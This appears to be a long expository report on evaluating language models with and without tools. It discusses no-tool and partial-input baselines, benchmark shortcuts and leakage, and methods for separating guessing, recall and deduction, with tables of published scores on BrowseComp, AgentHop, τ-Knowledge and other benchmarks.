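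Models are poor judges of when to call a tool, so an ordinary run with the tool available can understate what the tool could add. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore compared a "no tool" run, an "always tool" run in which the model had to make a call, and a run in which it could choose. One task was to describe 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real conversations with ChatGPT. A grader scored the descriptions for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.70 without web search and 0.83 when it had to search. When it could choose, it never searched and scored 0.70 again, so comparing that run with the "no tool" run would not show whether the task needs search.

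In the forced comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it. This small difference hides larger gains and losses, because picking the better of the two answers for each item would have scored 0.94. Gains from search on some items added about 0.09 to the average, and losses on others took away about 0.08. Some tool calls do make answers worse, but part of this is probably noise. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, so two runs without search would also have differed, and picking the better answer for each item would have raised the score by chance. Repeating the no-tool run and counting how many answers change would show how large this effect is.

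### Handing over the right documents

Removing the tool shows what a model can do with no outside information. Researchers can also give the model exactly the information it needs, so that it does not have to find anything. On the shop benchmark, they would paste the customer's record into the question. If the agent scored 80% with the lookup tool and 98% with the record in the question, problems with looking things up would account for 18 of the 20 points it lost with the tool, and misreading the record would account for the other 2.

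In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on an extension of the customer service benchmark τ-bench. Agents work for a fictional bank with 698 internal documents on its products and procedures. Each of the 97 tasks requires an agent to find the relevant rules, using an average of 18.6 documents, and make the right changes to the customer's accounts. The people who built each task listed the documents it required, and two reviewers who had not worked on it checked that the list was complete and contained nothing unnecessary. The check matters because a missing document would make it look as if the model could not use the ones it had.

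| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No access to the documents | about 2% (average of all models) |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | about 12% (best model) |
| A way to search the documents | 25.52% (best model) |
| Only the required documents, in the prompt | 39.69% (best model) |

The score in the first row is about as low as it could be, because an agent can pass two of the 97 tasks without reading anything. Those two tasks check that the agent does not make something up when the information is missing. Shortcut answers therefore cannot explain much of the 25.52%.

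The last row shows that searching is only part of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.74% of the tasks with its best search method and 39.69% with the required documents in the prompt. Providing the documents raised its score by about 15 points, but it still failed about 60% of the tasks. In one task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open, and many agents failed because they handled the requests in the order the customer made them. GPT-5.2 completed 25.52% of the tasks with search, slightly more than Claude, but only 32.73% with the documents provided. With its reasoning switched off, it completed 15.72%, so the amount of reasoning matters in this test too.

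The second row shows that the best models did much worse with the whole collection in the prompt than when they had to search it. Measuring the upper limit on what better search could achieve therefore takes a run with only the required documents.

### Partial-input baselines

Researchers were removing parts of the input long before language models had tools. A partial-input baseline is a model that is given only part of each question, such as a network that answers questions about pictures without the pictures. The method became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true, or must be false given the premise.

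Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested SNLI, a large dataset made by workers who read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each, one for every label. A simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers' wording contained clues to the label. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo sticks in the caption was not taking money for them. Hypotheses that might be true tended to be longer. The best of three leading models that were given both the caption and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the questions the classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others.

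Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, applied the same test to ten datasets, and on six of them did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, their model scored 86.6% without the premises, while the best published result with the premises was 80.6%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in datasets written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences worked better on other models' sentences than on human-written ones, so the models' writing may share some patterns.

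In reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, replaced the question or the passage with random material instead of leaving it out, so they could keep the same model designs. They paired passages with random questions, or filled the passages with gibberish and inserted the candidate answers at random places. On questions that asked for a missing verb from a children's book, one model got 55.7% right with gibberish passages and 52.5% with the real ones. On SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text from the passage, another model's exact matches fell from 70.7% to 0.6%. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that papers always report scores with the question or the passage missing. Without these scores, readers cannot tell whether a new method is better at combining the question and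 the passage or just at exploiting one of them.

A no-tool run tests an existing model as it is, whereas researchers usually trained these baselines from scratch on the partial input. A no-tool run can therefore reveal information that the model retains from its original training and a small new classifier would lack. But it can miss patterns, like those in VSI-Bench's answer key, that a model would learn only from practice questions.

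A high score on partial input shows that a shortcut is available, but models given the full input may not take it. Srikanth and Rudinger, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), took questions that a partial-input model got right and edited the part withheld from that model so that the correct answer changed. Models given the full input still took account of the edited part, even though their training data was full of clues that allowed the shortcut.

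Training on a benchmark can make a model rely on its shortcuts. In one benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the agent's log contained no reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty one 99.7% of the time. When they filled in plausible reasoning after that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, from 58.8%. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels fell by between 31 and 99 points, from almost 100%. Before the change, they had looked like much better judges than GPT-4.1.

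A low score on partial input can also mislead, because some shortcuts appear only when the input is complete. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* with an altered version of SNLI. They made three copies of every question, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot do better than chance, since each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there. In another version, they put one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, and only the combination revealed the label, so removing either sentence would hide the shortcut.

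The real dataset had a milder version of the problem. A model that saw only the hypotheses got 70.1% right, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that one word, the model solved 15% of the questions that had seemed to require the whole premise. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera". A person would learn almost nothing from it, but children near a camera were usually smiling in the training data, so the model correctly chose "contradiction".

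A tool's output can also contain a shortcut. Suppose the shop's lookup tool always put the field needed to answer the question at the top of the record. An agent could copy the first line without reading the rest, but it would fail as soon as the shop changed the layout. The no-tool run would not detect this, because removing the tool also removes the shortcut. It also would not detect an agent that finds a leaked answer key through web search.

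## How much models answer with search removed

BrowseComp includes only questions that leading models failed when it was created, but by 2026 newer models could answer many of them without tools. Published scores without tools range from 1.5% to 44.5%, and they are hard to compare because researchers used different models, prompts and numbers of tries.

### BrowseComp without a browser

The highest figures are pass@4 scores from *LiveBrowseComp*, whose no-tool runs date from May 2026. The prompt instructed the models to check each clue against their own knowledge, settle on a candidate that fitted most clues, and not overthink it. These instructions help a model that can only partly recall an answer.

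In *Glasseek*, an open recipe for training and testing search agents, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models a single turn to answer, without access to the web or local files. GPT-5.5 correctly answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions this way. Open models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time, correctly answered 1.5% on average.

| Model | Parameters | Right without tools | Tries |
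|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 44.5% | any of four |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | up to 28% | single turn |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 25.5% | any of four |
| GLM 5.1 | 754 billion | 23.3% | any of four |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 22.5% | any of four |
| GLM 5.0 | 744 billion | 21.3% | any of four |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 19.7% | any of four |
| Models based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 1.5% on average | single turn |

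The four-try figures in the table are for BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp that comes with its own document collection. Results on the full BrowseComp set are similar. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4%, and MiniMax M2.5 again scored 44.5%.

MiniMax M2.5 is an outlier. The other five models given four tries scored between 19.7% and 25.5%, so a range of about a fifth to a quarter describes large open models better than the headline figure does.

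The number of tries explains some of the spread. A pass@4 score can be at most four times the average accuracy, so the small Qwen-based models could not have scored more than about 6% with four tries. Kimi K2.5 scored 19.7%, so most of this gap must have another cause. GPT-5.5 can probably answer more of the questions without search than Kimi K2.6, although their scores look close. Kimi K2.6 had four tries to reach 25.5%, so its average accuracy could be as low as 6.4%.

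Model size is the most likely reason for the gap between the small models and the rest, since a model with more parameters can store more facts. Size does not explain the order among the six large models. MiniMax M2.5, the smallest, scored highest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest, came fourth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lack of extended reasoning may have lowered its score, but the Kimi and GLM models did reason before answering and scored only about half as high as MiniMax M2.5.

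Some models may also have trained on benchmark material. Pang and colleagues call this internal leakage, meaning that a model absorbs the answers, the evidence behind them or ways of solving the questions during the later stages of training. Internal leakage could explain why a fairly small model doubles the scores of much larger ones, but so could training text that happened to cover the right subjects, and we can't determine which from a no-tool score. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's 28% to its broad knowledge, which is plausible, but their test would have given the same result if GPT-5.5 had learned some of the answers from a leaked copy of the benchmark.

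They also measured external leakage, in which an agent finds benchmark answers on the web during the test. Blocking the pages and files containing those answers lowered the accuracy of five search agents by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. So for most of these agents, leaked pages added much less than the 28% that GPT-5.5 could answer without search.

### Chinese questions, expert exams and assistant tasks

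*LiveBrowseComp* ran the same no-tool test on three other benchmarks. BrowseComp-ZH tests web browsing in Chinese. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a collection of very hard academic questions from experts in many fields. GAIA sets tasks for a general assistant that can use tools. The 24 scores, from six models on four benchmarks, ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%, again at pass@4. Every model solved at least a fifth of GAIA without the tools its tasks are supposed to require.

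The 62.0% was Kimi K2.6's score on BrowseComp-ZH without tools, counting every question it got right at least once in four tries. With tools, it averaged 74.8% per try. Search therefore added about 13 points if the model was right on all four tries for each question it solved unaided. If it was right only once on each, its average without tools was 15.5%, and search added about 59 points.

HLE tests expert knowledge and reasoning and was not built to require search, so Seed 2.0's 50.2% without tools is a good exam result and should not be counted as shortcut answers. Including HLE in the 38.9% average therefore makes that average harder to interpret as a result about search benchmarks. It is also unsurprising that tools added little on HLE for some models: 5.8 points for MiniMax M2.5, 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6.

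Other setups show larger gains on HLE. *AgentHop* includes public scores in which Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 40.0% without tools to 53.1% with them, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rises from 22.4% to 47.4%. Tools shrink the gap between these two models from 17.6 points to 5.7, probably because the smaller one can look up much of what it does not remember. But a low score without tools does not guarantee a large gain. Gemma-4-31B rose only from 19.5% to 26.5%.

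### Older questions based on Wikipedia

Many studies of search agents still use older question sets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose answers are in Wikipedia. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested two models without retrieval on 3,869 questions from five such sets. They counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference. DeepSeek got 36.65% right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%.

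Cai and colleagues started with 4,125 questions and dropped 256 that their agent answered without choosing to search, 182 of them from a set called PopQA. Without this filtering, these figures might have been higher. DeepSeek could still answer more than a third of the remaining questions without search, so the agent's decision to search was weak evidence that a question required it.

Scores with search on the same questions show how much this matters:

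| Model | Without retrieval | One agent with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 36.65% | 37.24% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.58% | 31.38% |

Search added 12.8 points for Qwen3-32B and apparently almost nothing for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek gain may be understated because the agent with search was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the result without search is labelled only "DeepSeek" and may come from a stronger version. Exact matching can also hide an improvement, because an agent that has read several documents may word a correct answer differently from the reference. On a measure that gives credit for overlapping words, DeepSeek's score rose a little more, from 46.21 to 49.06.

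Cai and colleagues ran the check to choose a model to write the final answers in their experiments. They rejected DeepSeek because its high score suggested that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, and chose Qwen3-32B because they concluded that it depended on the retrieved evidence. The choice was sensible, but their conclusion about Qwen3-32B is too strong. It scored 18.58% without search, which is 59% of its score as an agent with search, so memory and guessing could account for a large part of that score too.

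### Nineteen models on scientific papers

*AgentHop* has the widest comparison of models with and without tools. Each of its 1,011 questions starts from one computer science paper, and the agent must follow citations to one or two other papers that contain the answer. The agent has seven tools, including ones for searching by keyword, listing a paper's references and reading one section at a time. A run can last at most 20 turns and 200,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and each tool call uses part of a fixed budget. An agent that runs out before choosing one of the four options gets the question wrong.

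In the no-tool run, the model saw only the question and the answer options, and had to choose an option in a single turn. The table shows one run of each kind, with the lift calculated before rounding.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 |
| GPT-5.3 codex | 48.6% | 82.5% | +33.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3% | 79.0% | +19.7 |
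| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2% | 77.5% | +22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 76.6% | +28.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.6% | 69.6% | +32.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.7% | 64.8% | +33.1 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 25.0% | 59.5% | +34.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 56.4% | +38.1 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 57.3% | 54.7% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.1% | 48.2% | +31.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.1% | 44.1% | +32.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 14.5% | 41.3% | +26.8 |
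| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.0% | 38.1% | +24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.2% | 31.9% | +18.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 24.5% | 23.6% | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.8% | 18.6% | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.4% | 16.0% | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.9% | 13.3% | −5.6 |

Gemini-3 Pro answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly without opening a paper, more than 14 of the other 18 models did with all seven tools. The tools raised its score by one of the smaller amounts, partly because it had so little room to improve. DeepSeek-chat gained the most. The text of *AgentHop* places DeepSeek-chat's final score within a few points of Gemini-3 Pro's, but the paper's results put them 33 points apart. DeepSeek-chat nearly matches Gemini-3 Flash, which answered far more questions correctly without the tools.

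Small differences in lift are not meaningful because scores can vary between runs. In two repeat runs with tools, Gemma-4-31B scored 58.5% and 58.1% instead of 64.8%. Those lower scores would reduce its lift from 33 points to about 27. Scores for DeepSeek-chat and GPT-5.3 codex varied much less.

#### Models that did worse with tools

Gemini-3 Flash, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-32B all scored lower with tools than without. With tools, Gemini-3 Flash gave no answer in 31% of its runs, nearly always because it reached the token limit. It was right on about 79% of the questions it did answer, although these may have been the easier ones. Gemma-4-26B-A4B gave no answer in 44% of its runs. Qwen3-32B usually did answer, but it tended to look up titles and reference lists without reading the papers, and in 45% of its runs it never opened a section.

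A negative lift like this is very weak evidence about whether the questions need the tools. With a larger token limit, Gemini-3 Flash might well have gained as much as the models next to it in the table.

#### Scores below chance

Without tools, ten of the 19 models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and luck cannot explain nine of those scores. On 1,011 questions, a random guesser would score between about 22% and 28% in 95 out of 100 tests. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's 24.5% is within that range, but the other nine models scored 18.9% or less.

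The likely reason is how the researchers made the wrong options. They used GPT-5.4's answers to each question from the starting paper alone, from a neighbouring paper that did not contain the answer, and with no paper. The third option draws only on general knowledge, so it probably resembles what a model without tools would answer. Some models may also have lost points by failing to name a valid option. Counting how often each model chose each wrong option would show how much of the shortfall those options caused.

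The correction for guessing also fails when distractors are well made. With a floor of 25%, Gemma-3-27B's corrected accuracy would be −23%, which is meaningless as a measure of its knowledge. For the stronger models, distractors make the no-tool scores more impressive, because a model with only a general idea of the subject would often have chosen them.

#### Where the unaided answers and the gains came from

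Without tools, the six commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did no better on questions about famous papers. They averaged 54.4% on the most cited quarter of papers and 57.5% on the least cited quarter. They also did no better on older starting papers, which had been online for longer. These results count against simple recall, which should favor well-known papers, and suggest that the models worked out many answers from their general knowledge of the field. They do not rule out memory, since even a little-cited paper from a major conference may be in the training data.

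The gains with tools seem to come from reading the evidence. In 11,072 runs across all 19 models, agents opened every required paper. When they read a section containing the evidence, they were right 74% to 78% of the time, about 38 points more than the same models scored on those questions without tools. When they read only other sections, they were right 49% of the time, a gain of 18 points.

Removing only the keyword search lowered scores much less than removing everything. The models could still reach the papers through the reference lists, so DeepSeek-chat and GPT-5.3 codex lost only about 3 points and Gemma-4-31B lost 10. A report of a no-tool score should list what was removed, because "without search" could describe either test.

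### BrowseComp scores with search in late 2026

The best BrowseComp scores with tools are now above 90%. Steel.dev keeps a leaderboard of results, most of them from the models' developers. In October 2026 it listed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which runs four agents in parallel, at 92.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Kimi K3 at 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. AREX-2, an open model with only 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0%, close to GPT-5.5's 84.4%.

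The leaderboard doesn't show how the same models score without tools. The public scores in *AgentHop* also include only one BrowseComp score for most models, although they include HLE scores both with and without tools. The recent no-tool figures for BrowseComp come from outside researchers, who mostly tested models older than the current leaders.

Where models have scores both with and without tools, most of their correct answers seem to depend on search. GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of the questions unaided, which is a third of its score with tools. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has a public score of 61.0% with tools, and the models based on it answered only 1.5% without them, so very little of that score can have come from memory. Under the formula that removes unaided answers, GPT-5.5 solved about 78% of the questions it could not answer alone, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B about 60%. The gap between them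 is 18 points on this measure and 23 on the leaderboard.

The missing no-tool scores matter less for the current leaders than they would for a weaker model. If GPT-6 Astra could answer 28% of the questions unaided, then by the formula it used tools to solve 88% of the rest. If it could answer 50% unaided, it still used tools to solve 83% of the rest.

These estimates combine scores from different setups, which can introduce large errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.4% in its developer's test at its highest reasoning setting. The same model averaged 61.4% in *LiveBrowseComp*, where the agent could not summarise or trim its history when its context window filled up. Subtracting the same no-tool score from each would give estimates of the tool's benefit that differ by 22 points.

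## Telling a guess from a remembered answer

A model can score 20% without the tool by guessing, by remembering the answers or by working them out. A benchmark builder needs to know which, because each has a different fix. Spreading the answers more evenly only makes guessing harder. Preventing recall requires facts the model has not learned, and preventing deduction requires clues that reveal less.

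A model guesses from the prior when it gives a common answer that it would also give about a different person or customer. It recalls an answer when it states that particular fact from training. It deduces an answer when it uses clues to work out a fact it never learned, so changing a clue would change the answer.

Many right answers fit more than one of these definitions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) discuss a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can get to "United States" by combining two remembered facts, her birth in 1984 and the host that year. It could also give that answer because it has learned to connect an American actress with her country, or because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries.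 Famous answers are often hard to classify because training text mentions them a lot, which makes them both easier to remember and more likely as guesses.

A single answer can also involve all three. On the BrowseComp question about Plastic Man, a model might remember that he breaks the fourth wall and had a TV show, know nothing about the ascetics in his backstory, and name him because he is the best-known character who fits the other clues.

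### Comparing the score with the guessing floor

The easiest check is to compare a model's score with the guessing floor, because a model that relies only on common answers cannot score well above it. *CLADE* (2026), a study of how models answer when the evidence is deficient, asked a small model to match drugs with diseases, using facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not mention. The model picked the right disease from five options 25.1% of the time. Chance is 20%, so correcting for guessing gives (0.251 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 6%. By this estimate, about 19 of the 25 percentage points came from luck.

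The correction assumes that the model either knows a fact or picks at random. A model that could always rule out two wrong diseases out of the five, and guessed among the other three, would score 33%. The formula would estimate that it knew 17% of the facts, although it did not fully know any of them. The floor also applies only to totals, so it cannot be used to identify lucky guesses or to separate memory from deduction.

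Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) tried to separate lucky guesses from remembered answers on MADQA, their benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, such as government reports and company filings. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, they had six models answer the test questions without seeing any documents. They instructed the models never to decline, to choose randomly on yes/no questions, and to guess names, dates and numbers from common patterns.

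| Model | Right without documents | Yes/no or two-option questions | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75 (15.2%) | 34 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 (13.1%) | 32 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 (10.7%) | 29 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 (9.7%) | 27 | 21 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 (9.5%) | 27 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 (9.1%) | 32 | 13 |

The average was 11.2%. The paper attributes about 3 points of this to chance on questions with two possible answers, and about 8 to facts the models had memorised from public documents.

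The 3 points attributed to lucky guesses are probably the weakest part of the estimate. The paper counts half of each model's correct answers to two-way questions as lucky, but if a model knew nothing, all of its correct answers would be lucky. The number of wrong answers gives a better estimate, because a model guessing between two options should be right about as often as it is wrong. If GPT-5 got 34 of these questions right and 12 wrong, about 12 of the 34 were probably lucky. At most, chance could explain all the correct two-way answers, which make up about 6 points of the average, leaving 5 points for everything else.

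Not all of the remaining correct answers are memories either, although the paper counts them all as memorised. Some of its examples clearly fit, such as the year the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original opened (1934). But a model could work out from the letters that the Afghan ministry MOTCA is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, and 30% is a plausible guess for a debt collection fee. The differences between models still point to memory as the main source. The number of correct answers to two-way questions varied little, from 27 to 34, as expected if luck played a large part, while the number for the other questions ranged from 13 to 41.

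### Asking again without the subject

Researchers can look for individual guesses by removing the subject from a question and asking it again. Yang and colleagues replaced "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person", and in another version left out the reference to a birth. If the model still named the right country, they dropped the question, because its original answer could have been a guess. They also excluded questions if the person's name and the answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, so that a model could not succeed just by associating the two. Without these precautions, models seemed about three times as good at combining two known facts without writing out the steps.

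The same test would work on the shop benchmark. If a model says "London" when asked where customer 58213's orders go, and still says "London" when the customer number is removed, the number probably didn't affect its answer. However, the test can misclassify a remembered answer as a guess. A model that remembers the 1984 Olympics may also say "United States" when the question leaves out the identifying details.

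### Rewording and repeating the question

A lucky guess should be more likely than a remembered answer to change when the prompt is reworded. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) based a test on this idea. They gave language models incomplete sentences about people, organisations and places, such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in", with at least five wordings for each type of fact. They called an answer confident if it was among the model's three most probable continuations for at least five wordings, and treated it as guesswork if it appeared there for only one.

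They then tested whether confident answers were really memories by asking about made-up people. GPT-2 XL consistently completed sentences about the citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome" with Ukraine and those about "Balo Windhair" with Canada. The model could not have remembered either person. It had apparently relied on the sound of Nuvrome's name and, for Windhair, on the wording of the sentence. Stability therefore rules out erratic guesses but not habitual ones, such as saying "oak" whenever someone asks for a tree.

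To count an answer as recall, Saynova and colleagues therefore also required it to be correct and its subject to average more than 1,000 Wikipedia page views. They excluded answers that shared words with the subject, matched the country or city the model associated with the person's name, or came up when "he", "she" or "it" replaced the subject. They then applied the name and pronoun checks and the popularity rule to 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had assumed GPT-2 XL remembered. The model could have answered 510 of them from such cues, and about 365 had subjects that were probably too obscure for it to know. The two groups overlap, but together they include more than half of the 1,209 facts.

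GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, has public weights, so anyone can read the probabilities it assigns to continuations. With a closed model, researchers usually have to sample several answers instead. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as known only if the model was right in more than half of its gradable answers to each of four questions. Two questions asked for the fact in the original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

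Reversing the question is a harder test for a guesser than rewording it. A model that says "London" for every venue might sometimes be right, but that habit won't help it name the band when the question is reversed. Rewording made no significant difference to any of the 13 models, so giving the same answer to a reworded question is weak evidence that a current model remembered it. Failing the reverse question does not prove that the first answer was a guess, because models often find facts harder to recall in reverse. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

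Calderon and colleagues measured storage separately by giving the model the original Wikipedia text up to the missing fact. If the model could fill in the fact without extended reasoning, they counted it as stored. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. By reasoning before answering, models with built-in reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, and a far smaller share of those they had not stored.

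Reasoning seems mostly to have helped the models remember these facts, since the facts required no chain of deduction. So a model that does better in a no-tool run when it can reason may have remembered the extra answers rather than deduced them.

### Popular subjects and uncommon answers

If a model is remembering answers, it should do better on subjects that its training text mentioned often. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of fact. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. For most types of fact, models did better on popular subjects, and the link was stronger for larger models. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

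Questions about countries were an exception, because models answered many of them correctly but did no better when the subject was popular. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the models were often guessing, for example from the form of a name. When asked for a colour, models often gave the most common answer, red. A high score that does not depend on popularity is therefore a sign that a model may be guessing.

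A subject's obscurity is a less reliable sign of guessing for current models, which remember obscure subjects much better. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages and 84.6% from the most-read ones, but reasoning narrowed this gap.

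The popularity of a question's answer is harder to interpret than the popularity of its subject. *NanoKnow* (2026) studied a small model whose training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each answer appeared in that data. Without documents, the model was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. Either memory or guessing could produce this result, because a model trained on many mentions of a name is more likely both to learn facts about it and to offer it as a guess.

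Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing equally popular subjects, some with common answers and some with uncommon ones. Suppose they pick 100 equally famous British novelists, 50 born in London and 50 elsewhere, and a model gives the correct birthplace for 45 of the first group and 30 of the second. Guessing "London" is never right for the second group, so the 30 correct answers suggest that the model remembers about 60% of the birthplaces. If it remembers the same share of the first group, it remembered 30 of those and guessed the other 15. This estimate of guessing would be too high if London birthplaces were easier to remember, as the *NanoKnow* result suggests they might be. Researchers can check for this by also asking the reverse question.

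In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built questions for search agents, each from a chain of related facts around one "seed" entity. They measured a model's familiarity with that entity directly instead of using page views. The model first wrote what it knew about the entity without tools, then checked its claims against the web. Its familiarity score was the share of claims it could verify.

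| Model | Right without tools, unfamiliar seed | Right without tools, familiar seed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 46.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.7% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4% | 45.6% |

In this table, "unfamiliar" means the model could verify less than a quarter of its claims, and "familiar" means at least three quarters. The gap suggests that many of the right answers come from knowledge of the subject, since a guess from the prior would be right equally often in both groups. But Kimi-K3 answered nearly half the questions about entities it barely knew. It may have known other entities in the chain, or deduced the answer from the remaining clues.

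### Changing the names

Another way to stop models from answering from memory is to change the names in the questions. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of a collection of 6,290 encyclopedia-style documents, with the same facts and sentences but different names. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked in Toronto, became Caleb Ardent, who worked in Metrovale. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions with real names and almost zero on those with invented names, using a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. When given the relevant documents, models did about as well or better with the invented names, so the new names had not made the questions harder to reason about.

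This shows that the 20 points depended on the real names, but it doesn't show that the models remembered all the answers. Renaming changed the answers as well as the questions, and no model would guess a made-up name like "Metrovale", so renaming eliminated correct guesses as well as remembered answers. To separate the two, researchers could rename only the subject and keep the original answer. A model that still got the answer right would be guessing or using other clues.

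Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, gave Claude Opus 5 data on 286 gene-disease pairs and asked whether a drug programme based on each pair had advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. With both the names and the data, the model was right 78.3% of the time. When meaningless codes replaced the names and the data stayed the same, its accuracy fell to 53.1%, about what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. With the names but none of the data, it was right 83.6% of the time.

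They also tested questions that asked the model to pick a gene from a list of candidates. Hiding the names lowered accuracy on these questions from 74.2% to 8.2%, slightly below chance. Either memory of the outcomes or general knowledge of biology could explain these results. A model that knows what a gene does can make an informed prediction about a drug, and the codes hide the gene's function as well as its name. Brilli and Georgila tried replacing the gene's name with a description of its function, but the model could name the gene from the description in 114 of 120 cases.

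### Asking the model what it remembers

Brilli and Georgila next asked the model to recall the recorded outcome instead of predicting it, and allowed it to answer "UNKNOWN". It gave an outcome for 238 of the 286 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them, close to the 84.9% it scored when predicting outcomes for the same pairs. It also had some idea of how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, which it could not have worked out from biology. The model had therefore probably learned some of the records. But whether it said it recognised a pair did not predict whether its prediction was right, so the probe cannot show which individual answers were remembered and which were guessed.

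Asking for extra details can help distinguish a remembered answer from a guess. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks models about past events and requires any model that claims to remember the outcome to add details such as the final score or the venue. A model can guess which team won, but it is much less likely to guess the score correctly as well. Someone still has to check the details, because a model may make them up.

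A model's stated confidence is much less useful. Across ten versions of Brilli and Georgila's test, accuracy varied by 63 percentage points and average confidence by only 12. When the researchers gave the model false names, it was right 20.2% of the time but reported 71% confidence. Asking a model whether it recognizes the subject of a question works a little better. When Liu and colleagues asked Kimi-K3 whether it knew the seed entity, it answered 84% of the questions correctly after saying yes and 57% after saying no, so a "no" was a poor guide to whether it would need to search.

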